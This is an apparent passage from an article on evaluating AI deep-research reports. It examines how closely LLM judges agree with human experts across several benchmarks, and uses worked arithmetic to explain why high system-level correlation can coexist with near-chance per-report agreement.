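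In a follow-up, the researchers took 20 questions with large disagreements and showed the experts 151 passages that they and the judge had classified differently as relevant or irrelevant. The experts also saw the judge's reasons where available. They could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Both groups kept their own verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective.

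Some of the near-experts had probably missed something that the judge's explanation made clear. But people can also defer to a confident explanation when they know only part of the subject, and this test can't distinguish between these possibilities. Showing some experts a plausible argument for the wrong verdict would help.

The researchers suggest choosing validators to suit the intended readers. If an agent writes background reports for policy analysts, a transport analyst with no special knowledge of bike-share schemes may be the right judge. But if the agent helps travel-demand modelers, the scores' agreement with that analyst would prove little.

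### Changing the judge

The results hardly depend on which language model judges the reports. Hwang and colleagues scored the reports again with six judges: Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, and a GPT-5 model with reasoning that scored only half of the questions. Agreement with the experts' preferences ranged from 51.5% to 57.1%, the correlation for single reports from 0.22 to 0.31, and the correlation for systems from 0.40 to 0.53. Claude did best, and did better without reasoning than with it.

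The judges' overall scores also correlated far more strongly with one another (0.73 to 0.92) than any of them did with the experts' scores. All six judges used the same four metrics and the same plain average. If experts care about something those metrics leave out, such as clear organization, replacing the judge won't help. These models are about a year old, and newer ones might do somewhat better, but switching to GPT-5.5 in DeepResearch Bench brought a gain of less than two percentage points.

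### Agreement figures from seven tests

The table compares these results with the main figures from six other tests. A dash means that the main results include no such figure.

| Study | Level | Score with people | People with each other | Systems | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | System | Tau-b 0.40 | – | 6 | Five hired experts |
| Hwang and colleagues | Report (pairs) | 51.6% | 55.0% | 6 | Five hired experts |
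| Du and colleagues | System | Pearson 0.995 | – | 4 | More than 70 people with master's degrees |
| Du and colleagues | Report (pairs) | 71.3% | 68.4% | 4 | More than 70 people with master's degrees |
| Ning and colleagues | Report (pairs) | Kappa 0.72 to 0.89 | Kappa 0.87 | 7 | Seven co-authors |
| Li, Chang and colleagues | Report (pairs) | 74% | 84% | 2 | PhD-level annotators |
| Cheng and colleagues | Report | Spearman 0.62 to 0.83 (ignoring the sign) | – | – | Analysts and other business experts |
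| Huang and colleagues | Report (within each question) | Tau-b 0.70 to 0.75 | – | 6 | Three experts |
| Luan and colleagues | Item | Kappa 0.69 | Kappa 0.62 | 10 | Three financial analysts |

No two rows are fully comparable. The column on agreement between people is the most useful for interpreting a result, but it also has the most gaps. A Spearman correlation of 0.8 could be close to the best any method can achieve or far below it, depending on how well the experts agree with each other.

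In every case, people connected with the test also validated it. Ning and colleagues did the judging themselves. They had presumably spent months discussing what makes a good report, so outsiders might agree with one another less. The systems they compared also differed so much, with clarity scores from 9.5 to 89.5, that many of the choices were probably easy.

Figures also change when one study cites another. Hwang and colleagues list ResearchQA with 75% agreement and three systems, but the original paper gives 74% and two. For DeepResearchGym, they list a kappa of 0.72, the lowest of the five values in the original paper.

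### How 0.9 and 52% can both be right

A correlation above 0.9 and an agreement rate of 52% seem to describe different scores, but one score can produce both. Suppose system X is slightly better than system Y. On any one question, an expert prefers X's report with a probability of 60%, and so does the automatic score. Suppose also that, apart from this shared leaning, their preferences are unrelated. They then agree on

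$$0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$$

of the questions, which is hardly better than tossing a coin when there are no ties. Over 100 questions, however, X will win the majority of the expert's preferences about 97% of the time, and the same is true of the score. They will therefore agree about 95% of the time on which system is better.

The score in this example shows which system tends to be better, but not which report is better on a particular question. Real scores usually provide some information about single reports too. The one that Du and colleagues tested had a correlation of about 0.6 within single questions on which the experts were reasonably consistent. But averaging can hide large weaknesses in a score, and it works best when the systems differ widely in quality. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, the correlation was only 0.40 even after averaging over many questions, because several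 of the systems were close in quality and the score ranked Elicit wrongly.

### When a judge beats the experts' own agreement

In four of the tests, at least one result is higher than the agreement between people, which is often called a ceiling because, in theory, no judge can match experts better than they match each other. We can't conclude from such a result that a judge is better than an expert without checking that both were measured by the same comparison.

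In DeepResearch Bench they did not, because the judge's verdicts faced the average of three experts. A simplified calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose one report in each pair is truly better, each expert identifies it 80% of the time, and the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs, close to the 68.4% that Du and colleagues found. The majority of three experts is right 89.6% of the time. A judge that is also right 80% of the time agrees with that majority on

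$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 = 74\%$$

of pairs. A judge exactly as good as one expert would therefore appear to beat the experts by six points. The actual figure was 71.3%, which in this model belongs to a judge slightly worse than an expert. The experts gave scores rather than votes, so the calculation is only rough, but it removes any reason to think that the judge did better than they did.

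Luan and colleagues found that a single judge and a single analyst agreed on 84.8% of rubric items, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%. If every item has a correct verdict and mistakes are independent, the analysts were right about 89% of the time and the judges about 94%. The judges' higher accuracy is believable for simple items, since people get tired and overlook things in long reports.

But the same figures would arise if the judges were just more conventional than the experts. Suppose three transport researchers compare two reports. One prefers the report that counts the mileage of the vans that move bikes between stations, while the other two, who haven't thought of the vans, prefer the other report. A judge that sides with the majority will agree with the researchers, on average, more than they agree with one another, even though the researcher in the minority had the best reason.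 A judge can score well on agreement by matching the views that experts share, but an expert's most valuable contribution may be a point the others missed.

In some other cases, the judge's agreement with people and people's agreement with each other are too close to tell which is higher. In *DR-Arena*, two experts audited 30 matches between AI search systems. The kappa was 0.91 between the judge and the experts and 0.88 between the experts, a gap that one or two verdicts could produce. If the experts could see the judge's verdict in the logs they audited, they may also have tended to accept it. The highest kappa in DeepResearchGym, 0.89 for clarity, is similarly close to the 0.87 between its annotators.

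The choice of systems can also raise a judge's agreement with experts above the experts' agreement with each other. ScholarQA-CS2's score agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other when all six systems were compared, slightly more when Elicit was left out, and over ten points more when only one good and one poor system were compared. Removing four systems is unlikely to have made the score itself better than the experts.

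### Noise or different preferences

The right response to low agreement among experts depends on why they disagree. If they are making mistakes, more experts and more careful instructions will bring the average closer to the right answer. But they may instead want different things from a report, and then there may be no single right answer.

The agreement rate can't distinguish between these explanations. Suppose report A has excellent citations and report B has much better coverage. If every reader slightly prefers A but is inconsistent, choosing it 60% of the time, two readers will agree 52% of the time. Now suppose instead that 60% of readers care most about citations and always choose A, while 40% care most about coverage and always choose B. Two readers picked at random will again agree 52% of the time. A panel of 100 would probably choose A in both cases, but in the second case about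 40 of its members would get the report they consider worse.

Hwang and colleagues favor the explanation that experts want different things from a report. One expert tended to prefer reports they had rated highly for relevance and coverage, while another gave more weight to citation recall and relevance. Experts also differed in how much they cared about background, organization and flow, which ScholarQA-CS2 does not score. The deep experts often called disagreements subjective, which also fits this explanation.

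These profiles rest on little data, however, because each expert made the detailed ratings on only five or ten questions. With so few questions, random inconsistency alone could make five people appear to have different priorities. Evidence from other tests suggests that at least some disagreement comes from correctable mistakes. In DeepResearch RewardBench, discussion raised the annotators' agreement from 63% to about 85%, although some of them may have given in without being persuaded.

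Experts can also differ about the criteria themselves. *FinAutoRubric* (September 2026) studied automatically written rubrics for financial questions. On each of 45 questions, analysts compared an automatic rubric with an expert's, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather grade with. A majority preferred the expert's rubric on only five questions. On 18 questions where the automatic rubric was longer, the three analysts preferred it in 39 of 54 judgments and the expert's in 13, with two ties. All 13 came from the same two analysts. If the disagreement were random, the third analyst would probably have chosen the expert's rubric a few times too, so the analysts seem to differ in taste, though the sample is small.

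The analysts usually preferred the same rubric, but their kappa was low relative to how often they agreed. This is partly because the automatic rubric won most of the time, which raises the agreement expected by chance. The kappa could therefore be misleading on its own, by suggesting that the analysts had no common view.

A better test would have experts judge the same reports twice, some weeks apart. If they often contradict themselves, the disagreement is largely noise, and averaging more judgments will help. If they repeat their own choices 90% of the time but match other experts only 55% of the time, they have stable but different preferences, and a larger panel will only give a more precise estimate of how common each preference is. Evaluators could then group readers by what they want and check the score against each group separately. A score might predict the choices of readers who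 care about citations but be nearly useless for readers who want completeness, and a single agreement figure for both groups wouldn't show the difference.
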